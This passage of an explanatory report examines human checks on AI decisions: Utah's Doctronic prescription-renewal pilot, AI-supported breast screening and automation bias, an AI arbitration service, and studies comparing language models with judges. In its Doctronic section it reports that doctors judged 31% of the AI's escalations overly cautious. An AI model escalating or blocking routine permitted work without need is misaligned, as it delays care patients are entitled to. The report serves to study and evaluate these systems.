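| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 0.24% (both phases together) |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on volume |

Even if the first phase produced no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about one patient in 84. The first phase can reveal a system that fails often, at a point when a doctor can still stop each renewal. Finding rarer failures requires the larger numbers in phase two, when the patient may already have the drug before a doctor reviews the renewal. Both percentages assume that each patient has one renewal and that doctors notice every failure, so the true uncertainty is greater.

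The third phase is a much weaker check. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes five serious, unrelated mistakes. A 5% sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about 41%. A mistake the system repeats for every patient on a certain drug would be easier to find, as with the furniture shop's made-to-order refunds. The Office could improve the odds by sampling riskier drugs, such as blood thinners, more heavily.

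The agreement also lists the measures that Doctronic must track, including how often its doctors agree with the AI. Officials have told the state's Medical Licensing Board that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two starts, but the agreement doesn't set a required level for any of the measures.

Published accounts of the phases differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, applies the first threshold, 250 renewals, to each class of drug. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) applies both thresholds, 250 and 1,000, to each group of medicines. The agreement counts patients and doesn't mention separate thresholds for drug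 groups, but the Office can amend the safety plan in writing. Counting by group would help explain why the pilot stayed in phase one for so long, because the agreement sorts its drugs into nine groups and as many as 2,250 requests would then need advance review.

### Five months of results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctors judged 31% of the clinical escalations overly cautious. If those rates held for 1,000 requests, and all the escalations were clinical, the results would look like this:

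| Outcome | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| **AI recommends renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agrees | 655 |
| First doctor wants more information, second approves | 43 |
| Neither doctor approves | 22 |
| **AI escalates to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor agrees that escalation was needed | 193 |
| Doctor finds it overly cautious | 87 |

Doctronic has publicly cited the 97% as its rate of agreement with human doctors, but its counting method can only raise the figure. A second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about, and one approval was enough to count as agreement. If both doctors had to approve, the rate could be at most 91%, the share the first doctor approved. If a second doctor had also reviewed those 655 renewals and questioned 5% of them, the rate would have been 86%.

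In the 65 cases where the first doctor hesitated, the doctors wanted more information, according to TechTarget, such as a laboratory result to confirm that the drug was still suitable. These cases are therefore not necessarily errors. Doctronic rated the risk in its early disagreements no higher than "minor-to-moderate".

If the second doctor was always right, the first doctor's review held up 43 sound renewals to stop 22 doubtful ones. Dropping the review would then be better under the review formula, which counts all errors equally, but a day's wait for a blood test usually matters less than a dangerous renewal. Leaving aside the doctor's time, review is worthwhile on these numbers if the average doubtful renewal would do more than about twice as much harm as the average unnecessary delay.

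Agreement between the doctor and the AI is a poor measure of safety when both are missing the same information. The reviewing doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the woman taking lisinopril forgets to mention her kidney test, the AI recommends renewal, the doctor approves it, and the case counts as a success. The doctors also work for Doctronic, which wants the system to succeed, and they may lean towards a recommendation they have already seen. In a stricter test, independent doctors would have the patient's full medical record and decide before seeing the AI's recommendation.

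Health outcomes would be better evidence, but few have been reported so far. About three months into the pilot, the Office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. It added that most measures of benefit would come in later phases. The company says there have been no adverse events. Data it gave the state, obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Even if none of those 600 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200. Any harm that no one connected to a renewal would also go uncounted.

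The same data give a share of at most 26% (fewer than 600 out of 2,317), far below the 72%. The two figures cover different periods, and "completed" may mean something narrower than "recommended". Another likely reason for the gap is that many people abandoned their request, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list. If so, the May results describe only the patients who got as far as a recommendation, and the pilot quickly renews prescriptions for a much smaller share of those who try it than 72% suggests.

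Doctronic could raise that share by making the system less cautious. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates unnecessarily. The state's Office has welcomed the caution and says it is in no hurry to reduce it. A less cautious system would avoid some of the 87 unnecessary escalations, but it might also approve renewals for some of the 193 patients who did need a doctor. The 91% agreement rate would no longer apply after any substantial change, so the company would need to repeat at least part of phase one.

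### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) demanded the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that a renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Patients who skip that reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The members also objected that they had learned of the pilot only after it was live. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) of the Associated Press found that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme is a doctor, although the state says medical professionals reviewed the plan before the launch.

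Officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal in advance, that the agreement requires patients to see a clinician at regular intervals, and that the board's role is advisory. The required visits partly address the worry about patients going years without seeing a clinician. But the advance review of every renewal applies only to phase one, and the board was objecting to renewals without a doctor's reassessment, which phases two and three are meant to allow. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

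Critics also wanted Doctronic to consult each patient's medical record, which would show the test results and diagnoses that Surescripts lacks. In its May memorandum, the Office considered whether to require access to the record or a free video appointment, encourage patients to accept one of them, or leave the pilot as it was. It recommended encouraging patients. Doctronic would ask each patient on the first or second visit and note the reason if the patient declined.

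The Office's best argument is that ordinary renewals often rest on little information too. A doctor covering for a colleague may clear a queue of requests with only a brief look at recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency 30-day refill from dispensing records. Requiring records would also exclude some people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The pilot should therefore be compared with the renewals patients actually get, which may involve little more scrutiny than an insurer's batch denial. However, the Office admits that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

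The Office's other main argument is less convincing. It reasons that requiring a medical record would add little because the pilot already excludes the drugs for which a record matters most. Yet in the same memorandum, the Office asks Doctronic to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and to have current laboratory values on file before renewing three drugs that prevent blood clots. It also asks for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of the diuretic chlorthalidone. All five were on the list of eligible drugs, so the list evidently included medicines for which a record matters.

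### The case from missed medication

Doctronic and the Office argue that refusing to automate also harms patients. One estimate links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and some patients stop taking a drug simply because the prescription ran out. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. In Utah, a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while an AI interview takes minutes. Automation would also help doctors. Mello points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that patients who email for a renewal are asking doctors for unpaid work, often on a prescription that changes little from year to year.

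A renewal service could prevent far fewer than 30% of the 125,000 deaths. Pavelle includes people who can't afford their medicine among those facing friction, and a $4 renewal doesn't make the drug cheaper. Other patients forget doses or stop because of side effects. Many of Doctronic's users could presumably have got the same renewal from their own doctor a few days later. The benefit comes from people who would otherwise have gone without, and nobody yet knows how many of them use the service. The Office could estimate it by comparing how regularly Doctronic's patients and similar patients elsewhere collect their medicine.

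The time saved is just as uncertain. As long as a doctor must approve each renewal, the patient's wait depends on how soon the doctor reviews it. The agreement makes the time from request to pharmacy a benchmark only in phase three.

### Developments since August

In August 2026, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one and that the Office had begun an independent review of the interactions Doctronic's doctors had assessed. Neither the Office nor the company appears to have announced the review's findings or a move to phase two by early December. The agreement's first 12 months ended in late October, but the pilot was still operating on 1 December, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

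In October Utah approved three more pilots with other companies, including ones for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the pilots also cover first prescriptions for acne. Doctronic's system may not issue first prescriptions, which are harder because the patient has no history with the drug. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these pilots too could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. This time the state announced outside evaluators alongside the pilots, which could avoid the problem of a company's own doctors grading its system.

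The Office also posted a draft law on 24 November that would define what counts as a doctor's review. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a clinician would have to assess each output before it reached the patient and be able to change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards would not count, so phases two and three would involve no meaningful review. Systems without such review could still operate, but only under an agreement like Doctronic's, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Review by a doctor with too many cases or too little time would not count either. To apply that rule to phase one, the Office would need to know how long Doctronic's doctors spend on each renewal, which the agreement does not specifically require the company to report.

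## Reading medical scans: when a human check prevents errors and when it adds them

Doctronic's results mostly show whether doctors agreed with the AI. Breast screening allows a better test, because many cancers missed by screening are found within a couple of years. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Many countries are short of radiologists, so researchers have tested how much of this work AI can take over. Smaller experiments have examined what doctors do when the AI is wrong.

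### MASAI: choosing how many people look

The first randomised trial of AI in breast screening was Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022 it assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported reading worked:

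1. Software gives each woman's scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads the scans that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
3. The radiologist can see the score from the start, but turns on the AI's marks around suspicious spots only after reading the images.
4. The radiologist decides whether to recall the woman, or refers a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

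The AI alone decided which scans got a second reader, and only about 7% did. Radiologists still made every decision to recall a woman.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |

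Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main outcome, in the last row of the table, was the number of cancers found between screenings, which Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* correctly reported that this number fell by 12%, but chance could easily explain the difference. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse, and its data make an increase of more than 18% in these cancers unlikely.

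It is less clear how much finding the extra cancers at screening helped the women. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Unless the difference is due to chance, the other 65 would have surfaced later or never caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours, and the lowest-grade early growths did not increase, which suggests that the AI mainly helped radiologists find real cancers sooner. But MASAI did not measure deaths or unnecessary treatment, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*.

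The radiologists' check prevented many false alarms. The software flagged 655 women's scans as extra-high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false, and they recalled only 39% of them. Recalling all 655 would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 they did recall, an increase of more than a third.

Other programmes have saved similar amounts of work, but few have found so many more cancers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis covering more than a million examinations, found that cancer detection with AI was on average the same as with standard double reading, and identified MASAI as an outlier among the triage studies. In a German study of 463,094 women, described in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 with AI, though the study was not randomised.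 The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez told Science Media Centre Spain that MASAI tested one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced readers. Many Swedish regions have already adopted the method.

### Following wrong advice

MASAI's radiologists used a system that was usually right. Dratsch and colleagues studied what happens when the AI is wrong in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

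The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45.5%. These gaps probably exaggerate the harm, because they compare different mammograms, and the ones with wrong suggestions may have been harder to grade. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those from systems in clinical use.

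*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) reports a Swedish experiment in which 259 primary care doctors and medical students saw 21 photographs of children's eardrums for 30 seconds each, first without AI and then with it. The fictitious AI gave wrong advice on three images. With AI, participants diagnosed 83% of the other images correctly but only 25% of those three. That gap of 58 percentage points overstates the harm from the wrong advice, because participants had diagnosed only 41% of the same three images correctly without AI, so the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 16 points.

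Experience protects some doctors from wrong AI advice, but the effect varies between studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in the brain. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 23% of ratings, down from 63%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. But *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that years of experience did not reliably predict which of 140 radiologists would benefit from AI. So a hospital can't assume that a senior reviewer will catch the AI's errors.

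AI can also mislead by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 scans with and without AI marks. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. MASAI's radiologists still found more cancers overall, despite any they overlooked because the AI had not flagged them.

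People follow bad advice from other people too. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. Training may not be enough to prevent this. In one trial of 44 doctors, wrong suggestions from a language model made their reasoning less accurate even though all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group to compare against, so the course may have helped somewhat.

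### Rejecting good advice

In the eardrum experiment, doctors made more errors by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. The AI was right on 18 of the 21 images. With its advice, the doctors diagnosed about 16 correctly on average, two fewer than if they had always followed it. In terms of the review formula, they caught 25% of the AI's errors and wrongly reversed 17% of its correct answers, but it gave six times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

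The invented system was right 86% of the time, which is a plausible rate. Hedman and colleagues cite a real system that correctly diagnosed 96% of another set of eardrum images, compared with 65% for clinicians. But doctors in a clinic can also test how the eardrum moves, so they might do better there than with photographs alone.

Doctors can resist an AI's advice even when it makes no mistakes. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments chest X-rays and then the output of an AI that was always right. In 339 responses, the doctor at first missed a subtle collapsed lung. After seeing the AI's alert, doctors ordered a follow-up scan in 62% of these cases but still did nothing in the other 38%. Nearly a third of the survey answers were logically inconsistent, so the exact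 percentages may not be reliable.

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied why good AI predictions may not help radiologists. They gave professional radiologists chest X-rays with or without the predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not. The predictions helped when the AI was confident but made diagnoses worse when it was uncertain.

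The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight when combining it with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same image. Suppose there is a 50% chance of disease before anyone looks at the scan, and the radiologist and the AI each put it at 80% afterwards. The combined chance would be 94% if their evidence were independent, but it is still 80% if both are reacting to the same shadow.

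Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a hospital should usually give each scan either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. The AI would handle the scans on which it makes confident predictions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky reached a similar conclusion in a later study of fact-checking.

Large studies support the first half of that advice, which is to let AI handle some scans. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that AI systems could sort about 42% of chest X-rays on average without a radiologist. A 2026 Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, compared two methods of reading scans from the same 31,301 women. In the AI method, no radiologist read the scans that the AI rated low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with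 AI support. The reading workload fell by 64%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But about 15% more women were called back for further tests, which missed the trial's target for recalls.

Neither MASAI nor the Spanish trial tested withholding the AI's opinion from radiologists who read the uncertain scans. In MASAI, readers saw the AI's marks only at the end, so they had to form a view of the images first. This may have reduced automation bias, but the trial did not compare it with showing the marks immediately.

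### When pairs beat the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, found that human-AI pairs usually beat people working alone but did worse on average than the better partner. Working together tended to help when the person was the better partner and hurt when the AI was. Pairs also did worse at making decisions than at creating content. The first two rows below come from studies in that meta-analysis, and the other two come from medical experiments published after the period it covered.

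| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing eardrum photographs | 64% | 86% | 75% |
| Working through written medical cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

A likely explanation is that people who know the subject better than the AI can also tell when to ignore it. Birdwatchers may recognise a bad suggestion, but people who can barely spot a fake review have little basis for judging when the AI is wrong. The last row comes from a trial of 50 doctors with GPT-4, which is several generations old. A stronger model might help doctors more, but it would also raise the score that doctor and AI together have to beat.

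*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a more recent and seemingly more favourable review, found that 86% of 140 studies reported benefits. Those benefits included speed and user acceptance as well as accuracy, and were generally measured against people working without AI. The review also cites an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which AI could improve doctors' performance, but doctors using AI seldom did better than both doctors alone and AI alone. The 86% figure is encouraging for a hospital choosing between doctors with AI and doctors without it, but a hospital deciding whether to keep a doctor involved needs a comparison with AI alone, which many studies leave out.

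MASAI leaves it out too. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises the closest evidence, which comes from ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening study. When AI was the only first reader and radiologists discussed the scans it flagged, screening found 98% as many cancers as it did with two radiologists (plausible range 93% to 104%). AI could therefore replace both first readers with little or no loss of detection, but radiologists still judged the scans it flagged.

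### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who relies on AI every day may get worse at the task without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths, and compared only the procedures done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

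If the doctors had lost skill, they were missing adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and Sánchez notes that the mix of patients or the season could explain the fall in detection. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed to workload. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been tired.

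Even a real loss of this size would not necessarily make AI a bad choice. In two randomised trials, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If a clinic gained that much with AI and lost six points without it, it would detect adenomas in more patients overall once it used AI in roughly 30% to 40% of procedures. Patients treated while the system was unavailable would still be worse off. The clinic could also overestimate the AI's benefit if it compared assisted doctors with colleagues whose unaided skill the AI had already weakened. A better study would randomly assign doctors to use AI routinely or not, then test all of them without it several months later.

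### When a human check is worth adding

A human check is most likely to help when the reviewer is better than the AI at the cases being checked. Hospitals need to measure this themselves, because a system may perform differently on their patients. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's AI found more cancers than the first human reader on past British mammograms. When 12 sites ran it on new scans, without letting it affect care, the scans differed enough that its threshold for flagging a case needed adjusting. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning system before anyone evaluated it independently. The evaluation found that the system missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor seeing one patient at a time could hardly notice this pattern.

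A weaker reviewer can still help if they have information the AI lacks. Clinical histories improved radiologists' diagnoses in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. In MASAI's AI group, 169 of the 1,110 recalls came from symptoms the women reported, which were not available to the image software. Doctronic's reviewing doctors lacked this advantage because they worked from the information the AI had gathered.

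Reviewers also need enough time, though evidence on this is more limited than one might expect. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make participants rely more heavily on the wrong advice when they followed it. Swaroop and colleagues used logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024) and found that time pressure changed which forms of AI help worked best. In *MDEF-AI* (2026), Karraz and Shahin suggest that hurried doctors may treat the absence of an AI alert as an all-clear, but they have not tested this.

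MASAI saved work mainly by removing second readings, without requiring radiologists to read each scan faster. Cigna's doctors signed every denial but spent about a second on each. An organisation that must cut review time may do better to review fewer cases properly than to rush through all of them. MASAI's 44% reduction was in the number of readings, so the reduction in reading time may be different.

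Finally, a human check is worthwhile only if the AI makes enough errors for the reviewer to find. According to OncoDaily's article on the Spanish trial, standard reading found 11 cancers in scans that the AI had rated low risk and that no radiologist saw under the AI method. The fall in workload implies roughly 20,000 such scans. Two radiologists reading all of them would do about 3,600 readings for each of those 11 cancers, compared with about 316 per cancer under standard reading. If radiologists are scarce, they will usually find more cancers by spending that time elsewhere.

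A programme that stops reading low-risk scans still needs to know if the AI starts missing more cancers, but a small audit would reveal little. At the Spanish rate, a sample of 1,000 low-risk scans would probably contain none of the cancers that a radiologist could have caught. The programme could learn more by checking how the AI scored the last scan of every woman whose cancer appears between screenings.

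## Arbitration awards drafted by AI, and experiments comparing AI with judges

Missed cancers often come to light later, but no later event proves that a judge decided a dispute wrongly. Lawyers instead ask whether a decision follows the law and whether similar cases get similar outcomes. AI systems might do well on both measures, and one now drafts binding decisions in private disputes. Researchers have also given language models and federal judges the same cases and compared the results.

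### From filing to award

In arbitration, two sides agree to have a private arbitrator, often an experienced lawyer, decide their dispute instead of a court. Courts usually enforce the decision, called an award, without reviewing whether it was right. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit founded in 1926, has offered an AI arbitrator since 3 November 2025. At first it handled only two-party construction disputes that could be decided from documents, without hearing witnesses. According to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, the Association built it on OpenAI's models and trained it on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards.

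Suppose a roofer claims that a builder still owes her $40,000. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), and the fuller description on the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the case goes through five steps:

1. The roofer files her claim online and pays $2,500, which covers the Association's fee and the arbitrator's pay. The builder has ten business days to respond.
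2. The roofer sends her arguments and evidence, the builder answers, and the roofer replies. Each has ten business days per submission.
3. The AI summarises the claims, the exhibits and the law. Both sides check the summaries and correct or comment on them.
4. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the Association's roster. The arbitrator edits the AI's summary of the key issues and comments on its analysis of them.
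5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing.

The award is due within five business days after the parties' time for comments ends.

The parties are good reviewers of the summary at the third step. The roofer, for example, knows which invoices she sent and stands to lose money if the summary omits one. But neither side sees the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so only the arbitrator can catch a mistake there. After signing, the arbitrator can correct clerical or calculation errors at the parties' request but cannot revisit the decision on the claims. The parties also agree not to hold the Association or the arbitrator liable, so the losing side bears the cost of a wrong award.

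The Association describes the AI's role in two ways. On its website, it calls the AI mainly an analytical and summarising tool and insists that a human always decides. Under its rules, the parties consent to let the AI make "a preliminary decision", which the arbitrator reviews and finalises. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) worries that arbitrators will come to check the machine's reasoning instead of reasoning for themselves, and that automation bias will lead them to accept it.

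The arbitrator at least has time to do more than Cigna's doctors did. If the whole $2,500 went to an arbitrator charging $400 an hour, it would pay for about six hours. The order of the work may be a bigger problem, because the arbitrator begins with the AI's summaries and list of issues, whereas radiologists in the MASAI trial read each scan before turning on the AI's marks. The Association could ask arbitrators to read the submissions first and note who they think should win.

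### Claimed savings and missing results

The Association advertises awards that arrive 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less than in an ordinary documents-only arbitration. It now presents these figures as early results, but they had already appeared in a leaflet dated 8 October, almost four weeks before the launch (American Arbitration Association, 2025). Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The figures must therefore have come originally from trials or estimates.

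In February 2026 the Association gave the law firm Akin Gump a more optimistic projection, that a typical small case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75 (Akin Gump, *International Arbitration*, 2026). The midpoints give a saving of 44%, about twice the advertised figure. Either saving depends heavily on how quickly the parties file. The response and the three submissions can take 40 business days, or eight weeks, before the AI drafts anything, so a case can finish in 30 days only if the parties file early.

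The cost figure is also hard to interpret, because the Association does not say whether it includes lawyers' fees. If it covers only the $2,500 fee, a 35% saving implies that the roofer would otherwise have paid about $3,850. If her lawyer charged $10,000 either way, her total bill would fall by only about 10%.

The Association's page doesn't give the number of awards issued since March or the share of drafts that arbitrators change. In Law360 (2025), the construction lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler recommended measuring speed, cost, the quality of awards and how often losing parties challenge them, then expanding the tool's use if the results were good. The Association has extended the tool to commercial disputes, but still only those between two parties and decided on documents alone. At the launch, it also planned versions for larger claims, disputes with several parties and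 cross-border cases.

### What the parties agree to

The AI arbitrator requires the consent of both sides, whereas a patient cannot choose who reviews a claim for an insurer. The builder can refuse the AI process and have an ordinary arbitration. Gitman, an Association official, said in a webinar described by Mayer Brown (2025) that "no one can force you to do it". Once both sides have agreed, the rules let them leave only if both want to or if the dispute turns out not to fit the system.

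Agreement probably means most when both sides choose the AI after the dispute has begun. But Bates and Torres-Fowler expect companies to start writing AI arbitration into their contracts, before any dispute arises. If a large builder puts such a clause in its standard contract, a small roofer may accept it to get the work. Gorer sees a risk of two classes of justice, with human deliberation for expensive disputes and AI for cheap ones. But without AI arbitration, a roofer with a small claim might drop it because ordinary arbitration costs too much.

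On 22 April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court (2026) set aside an award by an arbitrator who had relied on AI outside a procedure designed for it. An adult-care provider had brought a claim against a public health body, and the arbitrator ended the case in August 2025 because the provider had missed a contractual deadline. Daily Jus' *No Delegation of Judgment* (2026) recounts the provider's argument that the arbitrator departed from the agreed procedure by handing the decision to AI. Every legal citation in the award was invented, which made this a fairly easy case. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), the court allowed AI to assist an arbitrator but not to drive the decision.

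An award would be harder to judge if its citations were accurate but the arbitrator had signed the AI's draft unchanged. Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a roughly similar challenge, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, for lack of jurisdiction. Prior consent gives the Association's awards better protection. A losing party could still argue that the arbitrator never exercised independent judgement, but would struggle to prove it without seeing the AI's draft.

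California legislators have considered restricting arbitrators' use of AI even when the parties consent to it. Senate Bill 574 would generally bar arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee lists the Association as an opponent of the bill. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* concluded that the version it examined would keep the Association's tool out of California arbitration. The legislature sent the bill to the governor in late August 2026.

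Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) think consent should allow far more. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, they propose private arbitration with no human arbitrator. They built and are selling such a system, Arbitrus, which they claim matches human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000.

People in court cannot opt out of a judge's use of AI in the same way. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) reports that more than 60% of 112 federal judges surveyed in 2026 had used at least one AI tool in their work, though only 22% did so weekly or daily. These judges still write or approve their own decisions, whereas the experiments at the University of Chicago tested how a language model would decide a case by itself.

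### A war-crimes appeal with four versions

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The materials came from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The earlier researchers had varied whether the lower court's decision followed precedent and whether the defendant had sympathetic or unsympathetic personal qualities, which should not affect the legal answer.

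This is a factorial design, which combines every setting of one factor with every setting of the other, so two factors with two settings each make four versions. The table shows how two imaginary judges would decide each version, assuming the lower court convicted the defendant. One is a formalist who applies the law strictly, and the other decides entirely by sympathy.

| Lower court's conviction | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
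|---|---|---|
| Follows precedent | Formalist upholds, sympathetic judge overturns | Both uphold |
| Departs from precedent | Both overturn | Formalist overturns, sympathetic judge upholds |

The two judges disagree in only two of the four versions. A study using only the other two could not separate the effect of precedent from that of sympathy. The design also uses a small group efficiently, because every judge's decision helps measure both effects.

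GPT-4o decided like the formalist, in that precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the earlier research had decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to act more like a human judge, but none worked.

The finding about the human judges is less certain than the one about GPT-4o. The experiment had 31 judges, so each comparison was between groups of about 15 and 16. Chance could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points between groups that small, and the experiment could therefore have missed a moderate effect of precedent on the judges.

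### A car accident and two kinds of law

In their second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on a more ordinary dispute. A driver gives a friend a lift, the passenger is hurt in an accident, and the court must decide which state's law applies. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes three factors that varied: where the accident happened, which party attracted more sympathy, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. Each factor had two settings, making eight versions of the case.

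A rule gives a definite test, such as applying the law of the state where the accident happened. A standard, such as applying the law of the state with the strongest connection to the dispute, leaves more to judgement, so a judge can often defend more than one answer.

GPT-5 followed the law in every run, while the 61 federal judges who had decided the same case in an earlier experiment did so only about half the time. This 50% figure is a poor measure of how much the judges differed from one another. Judges who chose between the two states at random would follow the law about half the time. If the law favoured each state in half of the versions, so would judges who always picked the state that pays injured passengers more, even though they would agree with one another perfectly.

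The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* recounts an April 2026 lecture in which Posner reported that judges reached different outcomes in the car case and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

### Is departing from the law a mistake?

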